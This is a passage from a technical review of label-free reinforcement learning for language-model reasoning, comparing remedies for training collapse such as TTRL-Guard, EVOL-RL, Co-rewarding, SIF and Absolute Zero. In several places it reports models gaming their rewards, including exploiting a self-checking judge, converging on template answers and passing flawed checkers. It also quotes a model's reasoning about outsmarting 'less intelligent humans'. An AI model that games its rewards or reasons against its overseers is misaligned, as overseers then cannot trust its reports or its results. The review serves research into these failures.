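Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward on problems whose majority answer keeps changing, and gives a small reward on those problems to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some updates on problems where answers once competed and one now dominates. In the earlier example with eight rollouts, the correct answer 15 had two votes and would just qualify for the small reward, but so would a wrong answer with two votes. The table gives average pass@1 on the four benchmarks, in percent.

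| Model | Untrained | TTRL | Reduced rewards only | Minority reward only | Skipped updates only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 26.8 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 44.6 | 44.1 | 43.6 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 58.6 | 59.5 | 59.0 | 59.7 |

Intervening helped in every case, though Qwen3-4B gained only about two points. The largest relative improvement, 54 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025, is between two and three problems out of 30. Only the minority reward directly supports alternative answers, and it did about as well as reducing or skipping doubtful updates, so much of the benefit may come from training less on unreliable votes. Lin and colleagues expect the method to work best when a model starts with 30 to 70 percent accuracy, because weaker models give too few correct minority answers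 to save and stronger models have too few problems at risk.

### Rewarding novel reasoning

Zhou and colleagues designed EVOL-RL to preserve variety throughout training. It keeps the majority vote but adjusts each response's reward by how much its reasoning differs from that of the other rollouts. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, and responses with similar numbers are treated as having similar reasoning. A response with the majority answer gets a reward between 0.5 and 1, and one with any other answer between −1 and −0.5. Within each range, more unusual reasoning scores higher. A response without a readable answer gets −1.

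The ranges don't overlap, so novelty never outweighs the vote. In the eight-rollout example, a response that correctly ends in 15 gets at most −0.5, while one that wrongly ends in 12 gets at least 0.5. EVOL-RL also adds an entropy bonus and raises GRPO's upper clipping limit, which lets rare responses with high rewards gain probability faster.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on three unlabelled sets: the MATH training problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The table shows pass@1 and pass@16 for the 4B model, in percent.

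| Training problems | Test | Untrained | TTRL | EVOL-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 20.6 / 40.9 |
| AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 4.6 / 18.5 | 17.1 / 42.0 |
| MATH-500 | MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 79.3 / 83.2 | 79.8 / 93.8 |
| MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 16.1 / 41.9 |
| MATH training set | AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 17.5 / 39.9 |

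Training with TTRL on AIME 2024 also reduced the model's variety on problems it had never seen, with pass@16 on AIME 2025 falling from 30.0 to 18.5. Across both models and all the tests, EVOL-RL beat TTRL by an average of 5.3 points on pass@1 and 11.8 on pass@16. After training on MATH-500, three other methods, EMPO, Co-Reward and ECHO, also left pass@16 on those problems slightly below the untrained model's level.

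The training curves suggest that an early loss of diversity needn't be permanent. Entropy and response length fell sharply at first under both TTRL and EVOL-RL. They stayed low with TTRL but later recovered with EVOL-RL, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose at the same time. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often at least one rollout was right on MATH-500 problems where the majority answer was wrong. Between steps 40 and 105, this share fell from 45.1 to 38.3 percent with TTRL and rose from 45.3 to 55.5 percent with EVOL-RL.

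Some of the variety was also in the solution methods. A larger language model compared pairs of correct solutions to the same AIME 2024 problem and judged that the two solutions took different approaches in 11.1 percent of pairs before training and 22.2 percent after. This is weak evidence of a change, because there were only 25 pairs from before training and 51 from after.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the novelty reward. After training on MATH-500, removing it cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2 to 27.0. After training on AIME 2024, removing it lowered the score by only about five points, while removing the higher clipping limit lowered it by 14. The same additions also raised pass@1 by 8.5 points on AIME 2024 and 7.1 on AIME 2025 when the reward used true answers. So part of EVOL-RL's advantage comes from improving GRPO in general rather than from recovering correct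 answers that lost the vote.

### How much exploration is enough

Jaeho Hwang and Uiwon Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strongly training must encourage variety to prevent collapse. They use "collapse" to mean that one answer has nearly all the probability, whether or not it is correct. This report uses the term "concentration" instead, to distinguish it from a fall in accuracy.

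The theory covers one problem at a time. The model always concentrates on one answer if exploration is weak and always ends up spread over many if it is strong. At intermediate levels of exploration, the outcome depends on how the model's answers are distributed at the start.

The simplest case has $n$ possible answers, a reward equal to the share of responses that agree, and a pull of strength $c$ toward giving every answer equally often. The boundaries between the regimes are then

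$$c=\frac{1}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad c=\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$$

With ten answers, the middle regime runs from $c=0.1$ to about $0.28$. At $c=0.2$, if the other answers are equally likely, a leading answer that starts below about 24 percent loses its lead, and the model ends up choosing evenly among all ten. A leading answer that starts above that level grows to about 76 percent. Exploration therefore works best early, because the strength needed to stop the leading answer from growing rises with its share until that share reaches one half.

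A more practical form of exploration is a bonus for rare answers. If $N$ of the $G$ rollouts give the same answer, each of them gets an extra $-c_b\log(N/G)$. The critical case is a group in which $G-1$ rollouts agree and one differs. The vote gives the majority a lead of 1, while the bonus gives the odd one out a lead of $c_b\log(G-1)$. The odd answer gains probability only if

$$c_b>\frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

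With natural logarithms, the threshold is about 0.37 for 16 rollouts and 0.51 for eight.

This assumes that the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so that the division scales the vote and the bonus equally. If the bonus is added afterwards, the division scales only the vote. When 15 of 16 rollouts agree, those 15 get an advantage of about +0.26 and the other gets −3.87, so the gap between them grows from 1 to 4.13. The bonus then needs a coefficient of about 1.53 to spread out a model that has almost concentrated on one answer. Keeping a model spread out from the start takes less, about 0.94 to 1.07, but that is still two to three times the threshold for a bonus added before the division. A coefficient that is large enough when the bonus is added before the division can therefore be too small when it is added afterwards.

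Hwang and Hwang tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 MATH-500 problems, half of which they chose because the model's initial majority answer was wrong. With eight rollouts and a coefficient of 0.6, the bonus should work only if it is applied before the division.

| Training | Problems concentrated on one answer |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 66 to 79 percent |
| Bonus after the division | 62 to 77 percent |
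| Bonus before the division | 0 to 2 percent |

The ranges cover five or six random seeds and exclude problems that were already concentrated or had too few readable answers. With the bonus before the division, pass@32 was 71.0 percent, compared with 56.1 percent without a bonus. Pass@1 was 36.5 percent with the bonus and 48.1 percent without it, and the untrained model scored 35.4 percent. The bonus kept correct answers available mostly by preventing the concentration that raises pass@1.

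The extra variety is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. When a separately trained model chose the best of 32 responses, accuracy was 56.9 percent with the bonus and 52.6 percent without it. The untrained model reached 60.3 percent, so with such a selector, skipping the training would have given better results on these problems.

This kind of exploration can't correct a wrong majority because it treats all answers alike. Suppose the wrong answer, 12, has more votes than the correct answer, 15. A bonus for rare answers can narrow the gap, but if the two ever tied, they would get the same vote reward and the same bonus on average, so 15 would have no advantage to move it ahead. Hwang and Hwang prove this for any reward and bonus that depend only on how often each answer appears. Sampling noise and updates from other problems can still change the order, and in one of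 their experiments the leading answer did change on some questions.

EVOL-RL's higher pass@1 doesn't contradict the proof, because EVOL-RL's novelty reward depends on the text of the reasoning as well as the answer counts, and EVOL-RL trains on many problems that affect one another. Hwang and Hwang also chose a harder set of problems, on which ordinary TTRL didn't improve majority accuracy.

### Cause, symptom or barrier to recovery

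Losing diversity doesn't by itself make accuracy fall. In Hwang and Hwang's runs without a bonus, most problems ended up with a single answer, but pass@1 still rose by almost 13 points. In He and colleagues' experiment, the model became nearly unanimous on 32 problems without collapsing. Jin and colleagues found that smaller labelled training sets left the model with less entropy, yet training on about 600 problems gave results comparable to training on 17,000. If low entropy caused collapse, small sets should be the most dangerous in label-free training, but on DAPO they were the safest.

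Concentration also can't explain why correct answers on DAPO began to lose votes they had been winning. Something else, such as a shared bias or a new exploit, must first put a wrong answer ahead.

Losing diversity makes a wrong majority answer much harder to correct. While the right answer still appears in some rollouts, training on other problems can raise its share until it wins the vote, as Wilson and colleagues saw on some hard problems. This becomes much less likely once all the rollouts give the same wrong answer. Results from Lin and colleagues and from Zhou and colleagues fit this account, since correct minority answers became scarcer under TTRL and more common when training protected them.

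Nobody has yet shown that keeping answers varied would prevent the large-scale collapse. Zhou and colleagues' main experiments use MATH and AIME problems, and Hwang and Hwang's longest mathematics runs cover 128 problems. A run on DAPO that kept answers varied past the point where majority voting normally fails would test this. If accuracy still fell, the shared bias or exploit would be enough to cause the collapse on its own, and the loss of diversity would explain only why the model doesn't recover.

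## Changes to training that delay or prevent collapse

Some changes to training slow the feedback loop between votes and rewards by making updates gentler. Others try to break the loop by taking the pseudo-label from a source other than the policy's current answers to the same question.

### Ordinary settings

He et al. varied one setting at a time when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base for one pass over the DAPO dataset. By default, they made one update per 64-problem step and sampled at a temperature of 1.0.

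The mini-batch size, the number of problems used for each update, had the largest effect. The model stayed stable for the whole pass with a mini-batch of 64, but collapsed within 20 steps with a mini-batch of 1, which meant 64 updates per step. He et al. attribute the collapse to stale rewards, because by the last update in a step, the responses and votes come from the model as it was 63 updates earlier.

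The number of updates may matter as much as the staleness of the responses. The run that collapsed after 20 steps made 64 updates per step, or 1,280 in total. The run that combined all the most stable settings made one update per step and collapsed after about 1,000 steps, so the faster collapse in steps didn't take fewer updates. An update based on one problem is noisier, but it needn't be much smaller, because optimizers such as Adam rescale gradients. Generating new responses before every single-problem update would separate the effect of staleness from that of the number of updates.

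The best temperature depended on the reward. With majority voting, a higher temperature delayed collapse but lowered peak accuracy. A temperature of 1.2 delayed collapse considerably for the two entropy rewards and for sequence probability, but with self-certainty it kept the model from stabilizing and reduced accuracy. The KL penalty helped little with any of the rewards.

He and colleagues conclude that the starting model, not engineering, determines when collapse happens. Their own results don't support this. The same model lasted under 20 steps with one setting and about 1,000 with the best combination, a fifty-fold difference. When they held the settings fixed and compared seven models, the collapse step ranged from 14 to 195, a fourteen-fold difference. (The two comparisons use slightly different definitions of collapse, so the ratios are rough.)

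The seven models collapsed in much the same order across different mini-batch sizes and numbers of rollouts. The starting model therefore seems to determine the order of collapse, though these settings strongly affect how long each model lasts.

### Why more rollouts can help or hurt

More rollouts per problem led to earlier collapse when He and colleagues trained on DAPO, but to steadier accuracy when Wang and colleagues trained on AMC.

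Wang and colleagues' theory explains part of the difference. A vote can be wrong because the sample was unlucky or because the model's most common answer is wrong. More rollouts reduce bad luck but can't correct a wrong majority, so they improve the labels on problems the model mostly gets right and worsen them on the others. For example, if a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60 percent of the time, a vote of nine rollouts picks the right answer 73 percent of the time and a vote of 33 picks it 88 percent of the time. If the model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time, those figures are 27 percent and 12 percent.

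More rollouts per problem also keep training going, because fewer groups are unanimous. When 90 percent of responses to a problem agree, a group of 32 is unanimous only 3 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a group of eight. On DAPO, which has thousands of hard problems, this leads to more updates, many of which reinforce wrong answers.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. He and colleagues recorded how soon a model collapsed on a large set, while Wang and colleagues examined how steady accuracy was on a small one. The results can both be true, but they don't support a single best number of rollouts.

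### Rephrased questions and a slow teacher

Co-rewarding, from Zhang and colleagues (a different group from EMPO's), changes where the pseudo-label comes from. In its rephrasing variant, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewrites each problem with a new setting but the same answer. The policy answers both versions, and the majority answer to each becomes the pseudo-label for the other. An answer that is in the majority only because of how one version is worded no longer earns a reward.

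This version stayed stable for 170 to 220 steps on 7,500 MATH problems, where majority voting and two confidence rewards collapsed on several of the models. But it too collapsed on 14,109 DAPO problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because the rewritten DAPO problems were too similar to the originals. Another possible reason is that rephrasing can't stop a model from giving every question the same answer, since that answer wins the vote on both the original and the rephrased question.

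Their majority-vote models learned something like this. One worked through a problem correctly to 142 and then put 0 in the answer box. When Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed under majority voting, its MATH-500 score fell from 73.4 to 2.8, but its MMLU-Pro score fell only from 51.1 to 50.2. Collapse under the entropy reward did wider damage, cutting MMLU-Pro from 50.2 to 28.1. Some majority-vote collapses therefore ruin the final answer but leave much of the model's other ability intact. In SRT's collapse, the reasoning also turned into nonsense.

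In the other version of Co-rewarding, the votes come from a slowly changing copy of the policy, called the teacher. At each step the teacher's parameters move a small fraction of the way toward the policy's, about 1 percent at the start of training and almost nothing by the end. If the policy learns a trick, the trick earns no reward until the teacher has learned it too.

The slow teacher kept training stable on both datasets, including for 300 to 330 steps on DAPO, or about three passes through the data. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 77.8 on MATH-500 with the slow teacher, compared with 83.6 when trained on true answers. The slow teacher led majority voting by 4.4 points before the majority-vote model collapsed and by 75 points afterwards, so the choice of checkpoint affects the score far more than the choice of method. A third version, which combines the teacher with rephrasing, scored 79.2.

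The teacher's schedule may make the method look safer than it would be in a longer run. Under the published formula, the starting model still makes up about a fifth of the teacher after 300 steps. In the last 100 steps, the teacher moves only about 8 percent of the remaining distance to the policy, so the labels are nearly fixed. If the same schedule were stretched over 3,000 steps, almost nothing of the starting model would remain, and a trick learned by the policy would have much more time to spread to the teacher.

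The baselines may also have collapsed early. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, three times the rate in He and colleagues' runs. With gentler settings, He and colleagues' majority-vote model trained on about 64,000 problems, counting repeats, before it collapsed. The Co-rewarding runs on DAPO stopped after about 42,000. The models differ, so the teacher may still help, but a run can stay stable that long without a new method.

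### Two rewards and protected tokens

Adding a second reward can help if gaming one reward lowers the other. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) combines EMPO's cluster reward with self-certainty. It standardizes each reward within its group before averaging the two, because self-certainty would otherwise dominate the average.

The two rewards failed in opposite ways when each was used alone on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The cluster reward led to longer and less predictable responses, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8 percent to zero between steps 120 and 140. Self-certainty cut the average response from about 990 tokens to about 100, and accuracy reached zero by step 200. With both rewards, accuracy did not collapse until about step 240, when it fell from 56.6 to 1.1 percent within 20 steps. A short template that always ends in the same answer would score well on both rewards,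 and the model ended up writing short, template-like responses.

To prevent this, Joarder and colleagues add KL-Cov, a rule that Cui and colleagues developed for training on true answers. It selects the 2 percent of tokens whose updates are expected to reduce entropy most and penalizes changes to their probabilities.

With KL-Cov added, no run collapsed. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model peaked at 73.0 percent and finished 340 steps at 64.9, while the 3B model peaked at 84.2 and finished at 80.1. Qwen2.5-7B ended its 240 steps at its best score, 91.5, although the same model had fallen to zero by step 100 when trained with self-certainty alone. Qwen3-1.7B-Base peaked at 81.9 and finished 200 steps at 80.1. KL-Cov was not sufficient by itself, because a run that used it with self-certainty still fell below 1 percent after step 200.

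It is less clear why KL-Cov works. Training stayed stable through step 280 with penalty coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.1, and the smallest of these is very small compared with advantages of around 1. KL-Cov also removes GRPO's clipping from the selected tokens, which may matter more than the penalty. Removing the clipping from those tokens without adding a penalty would test this.

The 1.5B model also fell 8 points from its peak, compared with less than 2 for the same model trained on true answers, so it may have been declining slowly when training ended. Joarder and colleagues ran each setting once, and they claim only that their method resists collapse, not that it always prevents it.

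### Selective feedback

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) still use self-certainty as the only source of reward, but more cautiously. A few tokens with extremely high certainty can make average self-certainty high. When they rewarded only the most certain tenth of tokens, accuracy rose quickly and later fell sharply. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the gain.

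The SIF method sorts the tokens in each response by certainty and averages their certainty in several windows, from the most certain tokens to the least. One response beats another if it is more certain in enough of these windows. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible responses to the same problem, and 0 otherwise. SIF leaves out responses too short to fill the windows and skips groups in which every response gets the same reward.

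This makes it harder to earn a reward with a few very certain tokens or a very short response. But a wrong response that is confident throughout can still earn one. The comparison can also keep rewarding confidence after all responses reach the same answer, when majority voting would have stopped producing updates.

Lu and colleagues trained three models on MATH and tested them on 12 mathematics and science benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy, with the final value before the best where SIF's results include both.

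| Model | Untrained | Intuitor, best | SIF, final / best | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 / 26.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 / 39.1 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 / 46.6 | 43.8 |

Intuitor's validation accuracy fell to zero on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, while SIF's final checkpoints stayed within 1.4 points of its best ones. SIF's gains also lasted to the end of separate 80-step runs on unlabelled test questions. With both Qwen models, SIF even beat training on true answers. Confidence is unlikely to be a better training signal than true answers, so some of that lead probably comes from SIF's filtering or from a weak baseline.

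### Training only bias vectors

*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) limits what training can change. It freezes the model and learns one vector for each of the 28 layers, adding the same vector to a layer's output for every input. This leaves about 100,000 trainable parameters in a model with 7 billion. The reward is still TTRL's majority vote.

They trained on the 500 problems of MATH-500 for 200 steps, with three random seeds. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 45.9 to 76.7 percent, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 79.5 percent. Training all the parameters instead gave 77.0 and 83.8 percent. The learned vectors also raised Qwen2.5-7B from 46.3 to 70.9 percent on 4,500 other MATH problems. But voting with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B already gave 73.4 percent on MATH-500, so training added about three points over voting.

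These results show that a very small change is enough for most of the gain. They don't show that it prevents collapse, because full training didn't collapse on these problems either. In Ding's theory, shared parameters cause collapse. A vector added to every input is shared by all of them, which is a reason to expect collapse on a large dataset. Training only the vectors on all of DAPO would test this.

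### Easier problems, fixed labels and early stopping

Shafayat and colleagues tried simpler remedies, such as training only on the easiest third of DAPO. This filter needs no labels, because it can select the problems on which the starting model's answers agree most often. The researchers call this a curriculum, although the model never moves on to the harder problems.

Wang and colleagues point out that filtering by agreement cannot distinguish a model that is confidently wrong from one that is confidently right. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, also relies on agreement, so it limits the damage when a vote goes wrong by chance but not when the model consistently favors a wrong answer.

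Setting the labels before training and not updating them breaks the loop more directly, and it made SRT much more stable. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method, a teacher that never changes. On DAPO, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 78.0 on MATH-500 with this teacher, compared with 80.6 with the slowly changing one.

The drawback of freezing the teacher is that its labels can't improve. Their accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base stayed at around 25 percent, while the slowly changing teacher's labels became more accurate during training. A model that trains long enough on fixed labels may also learn the wrong ones.

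Better initial labels would reduce this problem. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) search for labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other, then fine-tune the model on them. With Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, this matched training on true labels on tasks such as judging whether a mathematical solution is correct. But the method can find only distinctions that the model already represents well, and fine-tuning on a fixed set of labels doesn't test stability over a long reinforcement learning run.

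A small number of true labels can also help researchers decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at about the same time on different test sets, so a small labelled set can be used to locate the peak for the others. At 40 percent accuracy, a score on 100 problems has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a decline of two or three points. Early stopping only preserves what the model has gained, and SRT's peak accuracy was still well below that of training on true answers.

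### Delay or prevention

The table compares how far researchers have tested each remedy.

| Remedy | Model sizes | Training problems | Steps | Did it outlast the baseline's collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary settings | 1.7B | 17,000 | About 1,000 | It collapsed |
| Easiest third of DAPO | 7B and 14B | About 5,800 | About 1,090 | Yes |
| Rephrased questions | 1.7B to 8B | 7,500 and 14,109 | 170–220 and 300–330 | On MATH, but not on DAPO |
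| Slow teacher | 1.7B to 8B | 7,500 and 14,109 | 170–220 and 300–330 | Yes |
| Two rewards with KL-Cov | 1.5B to 7B | 7,500 | 200–340 | Yes |
| SIF | 1.5B to 3B | MATH | 80 in the test-time runs | Yes, on two models |
| Bias vectors only | 7B | 500 | 200 | The baseline didn't collapse |

Several remedies clearly delay collapse, but these runs don't show that any of them prevents it. On the 1.5B model, the two-reward run lasted only 80 steps longer with KL-Cov than without it. The main scores for Co-rewarding and SIF don't include the spread across seeds, so it isn't clear how often repeat runs would collapse.

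Fixing the labels is the change most clearly able to prevent one kind of collapse. Because the labels don't change during training, a new wrong answer can't become the rewarded one, however long training runs. But the model can still learn errors already in the labels, and the labels don't improve as the model does, which is what lets TTRL outperform the untrained model's majority vote.

The slow teacher and the two-reward method are meant to keep the reward improving with the model, so they need much longer tests. Qwen2.5-1.5B would be a practical model for these tests, since it collapsed within 140 steps under the cluster reward. Several runs of 1,400 steps, with a teacher that follows the policy throughout, would show whether these methods remain stable well past the point where ordinary training fails.

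## Rewards that come from outside the model's own confidence

Most of the remedies in the previous section still take the reward from the model itself. The reward can instead come from existing text or from a program that runs code, and training the model doesn't change the standard of correctness in either case.

When seven of eight rollouts share a wrong answer and the eighth is correct, majority voting gives the correct rollout an advantage of −2.65. A program that checks answers against the correct one gives that rollout +2.65, so the same eight responses produce an update in the opposite direction.

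### What an independent check changes

The check doesn't have to be perfect. Let it accept a correct response with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, and let $c$ be the share of responses that are correct. The average reward is $ct+(1-c)f$, so a correct response earns, on average,

$$(1-c)(t-f)$$

more than the average response. This is positive whenever $t$ is larger than $f$, however rare correct responses are. With $t=0.9$, $f=0.3$ and one correct response in a hundred, the lead is 0.59. Majority voting would almost never reward that response.

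A compiler or proof checker doesn't become less reliable on any particular response as the model improves, which is why He and colleagues expect this advantage to last. But $f$ is an average over the wrong responses the model currently writes, and training changes those responses. For example, tests for a sorting program that never include repeated numbers will pass a program that deletes duplicates. If training makes that program common, $f$ rises even though the tests are the same.

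Such a flaw in a checker is most dangerous on problems that are too hard for the model. Suppose 20 percent of responses are correct and 0.1 percent use a trick that always passes. Both earn a reward of 1, so an exact update multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and correct responses still outnumber tricks by 200 to 1. If the model never solves the problem, only the trick is rewarded, and it comes to dominate the model's responses. The trick can then spread to other problems through the parameters they share.

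Proof checkers come closest to removing this risk, but they check a proof only against the formal statement they receive. If a program mistranslates a problem into formal language, the formal version may be much easier to prove than the original.

Checking answers perfectly can also fail to help if the problems are too narrow. *CS224R Final Report*, a student project from a Stanford course, used Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. A proposer model learned to write the puzzles, and a rule-based program checked every answer exactly. The proposer's entropy fell to zero, and it settled on a single, hard difficulty level. The solver's accuracy declined throughout this training and averaged 40.5 percent, compared with 59.0 percent after training on an ordinary set of puzzles. Because the checks were exact, wrong rewards can't explain the decline. Yang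 and colleagues therefore treat accurate feedback and good training tasks as separate requirements.

### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He et al. also chose Countdown for their experiment on external rewards. For the numbers 3, 7 and 25 and the target 46, one solution is 25 + 3 × 7. A solution takes some search to find but can be checked with one short calculation.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and kept another 1,000 for validation. After the model wrote an expression, they prompted it again to check whether the expression used each number exactly once and reached the target. The model's answer, true or false, was the reward.

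Both models reached higher validation accuracy this way than with average log-probability as the reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, then recovered and stayed above 50 percent. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy exploiting the judge. The true reward rose throughout. At their default of 64 problems per step, step 200 falls in the fourth pass over the puzzles.

The paper is somewhat unclear about where the training reward came from, because it mentions using a reference scoring function to compute reward scores. That function can't have supplied the reward in the self-checking runs, because reward accuracy would then have been 100 percent throughout. The paper also calls the model's own verdict the reward used during training. The reference function must have been used to measure the results and to train the comparison run on true rewards.

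The recovery in reward accuracy is limited evidence that the exploitation stopped, since reward accuracy can rise just because the model solves more puzzles. If a judge approved every expression, for example, its reward accuracy would equal the share of expressions that were correct. The judge can't have approved everything throughout training, because identical rewards produce no update and the model kept improving. But the share of wrong expressions it accepted would show much more directly whether the exploitation had stopped.

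This reward is intrinsic by the definition used so far, because the model itself produces the verdict. He and colleagues count it as external because checking an expression is easier than finding one. The checking prompt has a fixed right answer, so a rare correct expression can earn a reward, which it could not under a majority vote. However, unlike a calculator, the model can get worse at checking during training.

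The judge's reliability also depended on the model and the wording of the checking prompt. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only the longer of two prompts, which told it not to look for a new solution and to reject anything that wasn't a valid expression. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both, starting above 60 percent accuracy and ending above 80.

It isn't clear how far the result extends to other tasks. The comparison included only one intrinsic reward, average log-probability, which was one of the quickest to fail on DAPO. Countdown also doesn't need self-checking, since a few lines of code can check the answer. Self-checking would be most useful on tasks where no such program exists, but checking an answer to those tasks may be nearly as hard as solving them.

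### Running programs

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a single model writes programming tasks and solves them, and running the code in Python determines the correct results. The method uses no human-written problems except one trivial starting program that returns its input. (This is a different group from the one behind Intuitor.)

Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might double a number and add 1, with input 3 and output 7. The model may have to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that gives the output, or write the program from examples. For the first two kinds of task, running the program shows whether the answer is right. When the model writes a program, it is checked on only a limited set of examples. Half of these are hidden from the solver, so it can't pass by listing the answers it has seen.

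As the proposer, the model earns $1-s$ for a task, where $s$ is the share of its attempts that solve the task, but it earns nothing if all or none of them succeed. A task solved once in eight tries therefore earns 0.875. Before accepting a task, the system runs the program twice to confirm that it gives the same output, and it blocks some packages that could damage the computer.

The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on three programming tests and six mathematics tests.

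| Model | Programming: before | After | Mathematics: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 | 61.6 | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 | 63.6 | 20.2 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 | 31.6 | 3.4 | 6.8 |

Zhao, Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models gain more. But that pattern comes entirely from mathematics, since the programming gains are between 3.6 and 5.0 points for all three Qwen models. The 14B model also did worse at mathematics than the 7B model before training. The larger model was probably at least as capable, so part of its 22.8-point gain may come from learning to present its answers properly.

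The evidence on stability is encouraging but comes from short training runs. On tasks like those in training, the 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 steps, while the 3B model levelled off. Each step includes up to 192 tasks, so 200 steps cover up to about 38,000, more than twice the size of the DAPO dataset. However, SRT's accuracy on DAPO didn't peak until step 400 or later.

Most of the benefit came from learning to solve tasks rather than to write them. Qwen2.5-7B's overall score rose from 39.8 to 46.8, or to 45.4 when the proposer was not trained. Task variety mattered more than training the proposer, since the score reached only 43.3 when the model trained on output prediction alone.

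Execution also checks only the result. The Llama model sometimes wrote disturbing reasoning before answering, including a passage about outsmarting "less intelligent humans". Zhao, Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that such training still needs human oversight.

### Predicting existing text

Ordinary text contains answers too, since every passage shows which word came next. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has the model reason before predicting the next token and rewards it if the prediction matches the text. The paper calls this reward "intrinsic" because it comes from the training text, but here it counts as external because the model can't change that text.

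*RLP* (2025) rewards reasoning by how much it increases the log-probability the model gives to the actual next token. If the token's probability is 0.2 without reasoning and 0.4 with it, the gain is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If the reasoning leads the model toward a different token and the probability falls to 0.1, the change is −0.69. Unlike self-certainty or an entropy reward, this reward doesn't increase when the model becomes more confident in a wrong prediction. The method raised the average benchmark score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by 19 percent. It can use any text, including web pages and academic papers.

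He et al. see these methods as a way to turn trillions of tokens into rewards. That much text exists, but using it this way takes a lot of compute. Ordinary pretraining processes a whole passage at once, while a model that writes eight lines of reasoning for each predicted token would have to write eight million for a million tokens. Many predictions also need no reasoning, such as the word after "the United States of", and a model that perfectly predicts a text containing mistakes also learns those mistakes.

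Another method that He and colleagues describe, DuPO, rewards a model when it can reconstruct the original input from its own output. A translation, for instance, should contain enough information to recover the original sentence. But copying the sentence unchanged would make reconstruction trivial, so this kind of reward also needs a check that the model did the task.

### Tools and second models

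Tools can also correct a majority vote without replacing it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds a language model that turns the calculations in each rollout into a short Python program. If the program's result matches the rollout's answer, that rollout gets extra votes.

In the earlier example, four rollouts answered 12 and two gave the correct answer, 15. Suppose a verified rollout counts as three votes. If only the two correct rollouts pass, 15 wins by six votes to four. But if two of the rollouts that answered 12 also pass, 12 wins by eight to six. A wrong rollout can easily pass when the model sets up the wrong equation and solves it correctly, because the code reproduces the same error.

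The table compares the method with TTRL on models with between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Each entry is the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | AIME 2024: TTRL | With tools | MATH-500: TTRL | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 | 20.8 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 | 17.1 | 61.6 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 | 40.0 | 88.4 | 89.5 |

The gains are consistent but small. A five-point gain on AIME is one and a half problems, and the differences on MATH-500 are smaller than the reported variation between runs. Liao and colleagues trained only on small benchmarks, for the usual length of a TTRL run, so the results don't show whether tools prevent collapse on a large dataset. Extra votes also can't help once every rollout gives the same wrong answer, because no other answer is left to receive them.

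A second model can score responses that no program can check. Gorbett and Shirazi score a response by the average log-probability that a separate, frozen model assigns to it. In their main experiments, they trained small models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, and used a 4B-class Gemma model as the scorer. Two AI judges then compared each trained model with its starting point on 805 other prompts, and preferred the trained model's answers in 52.5 to 71.4 percent of comparisons, counting ties as half.

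Tests with other scorers on Qwen2.5-0.5B suggest that much of this improvement doesn't require an outside model.

| Scorer | Preference for the trained model |
|---|---|
| Network with random weights | 55.8 percent |
| The untrained Qwen2.5-0.5B itself | 63.0 percent |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 70.0 percent |

Since 50 percent would mean no preference, training with the best scorer gains 20 points, and training with the model's own starting version as the scorer gains 13. The seven-point difference is a better estimate than the full 20 of what the stronger outside model adds.

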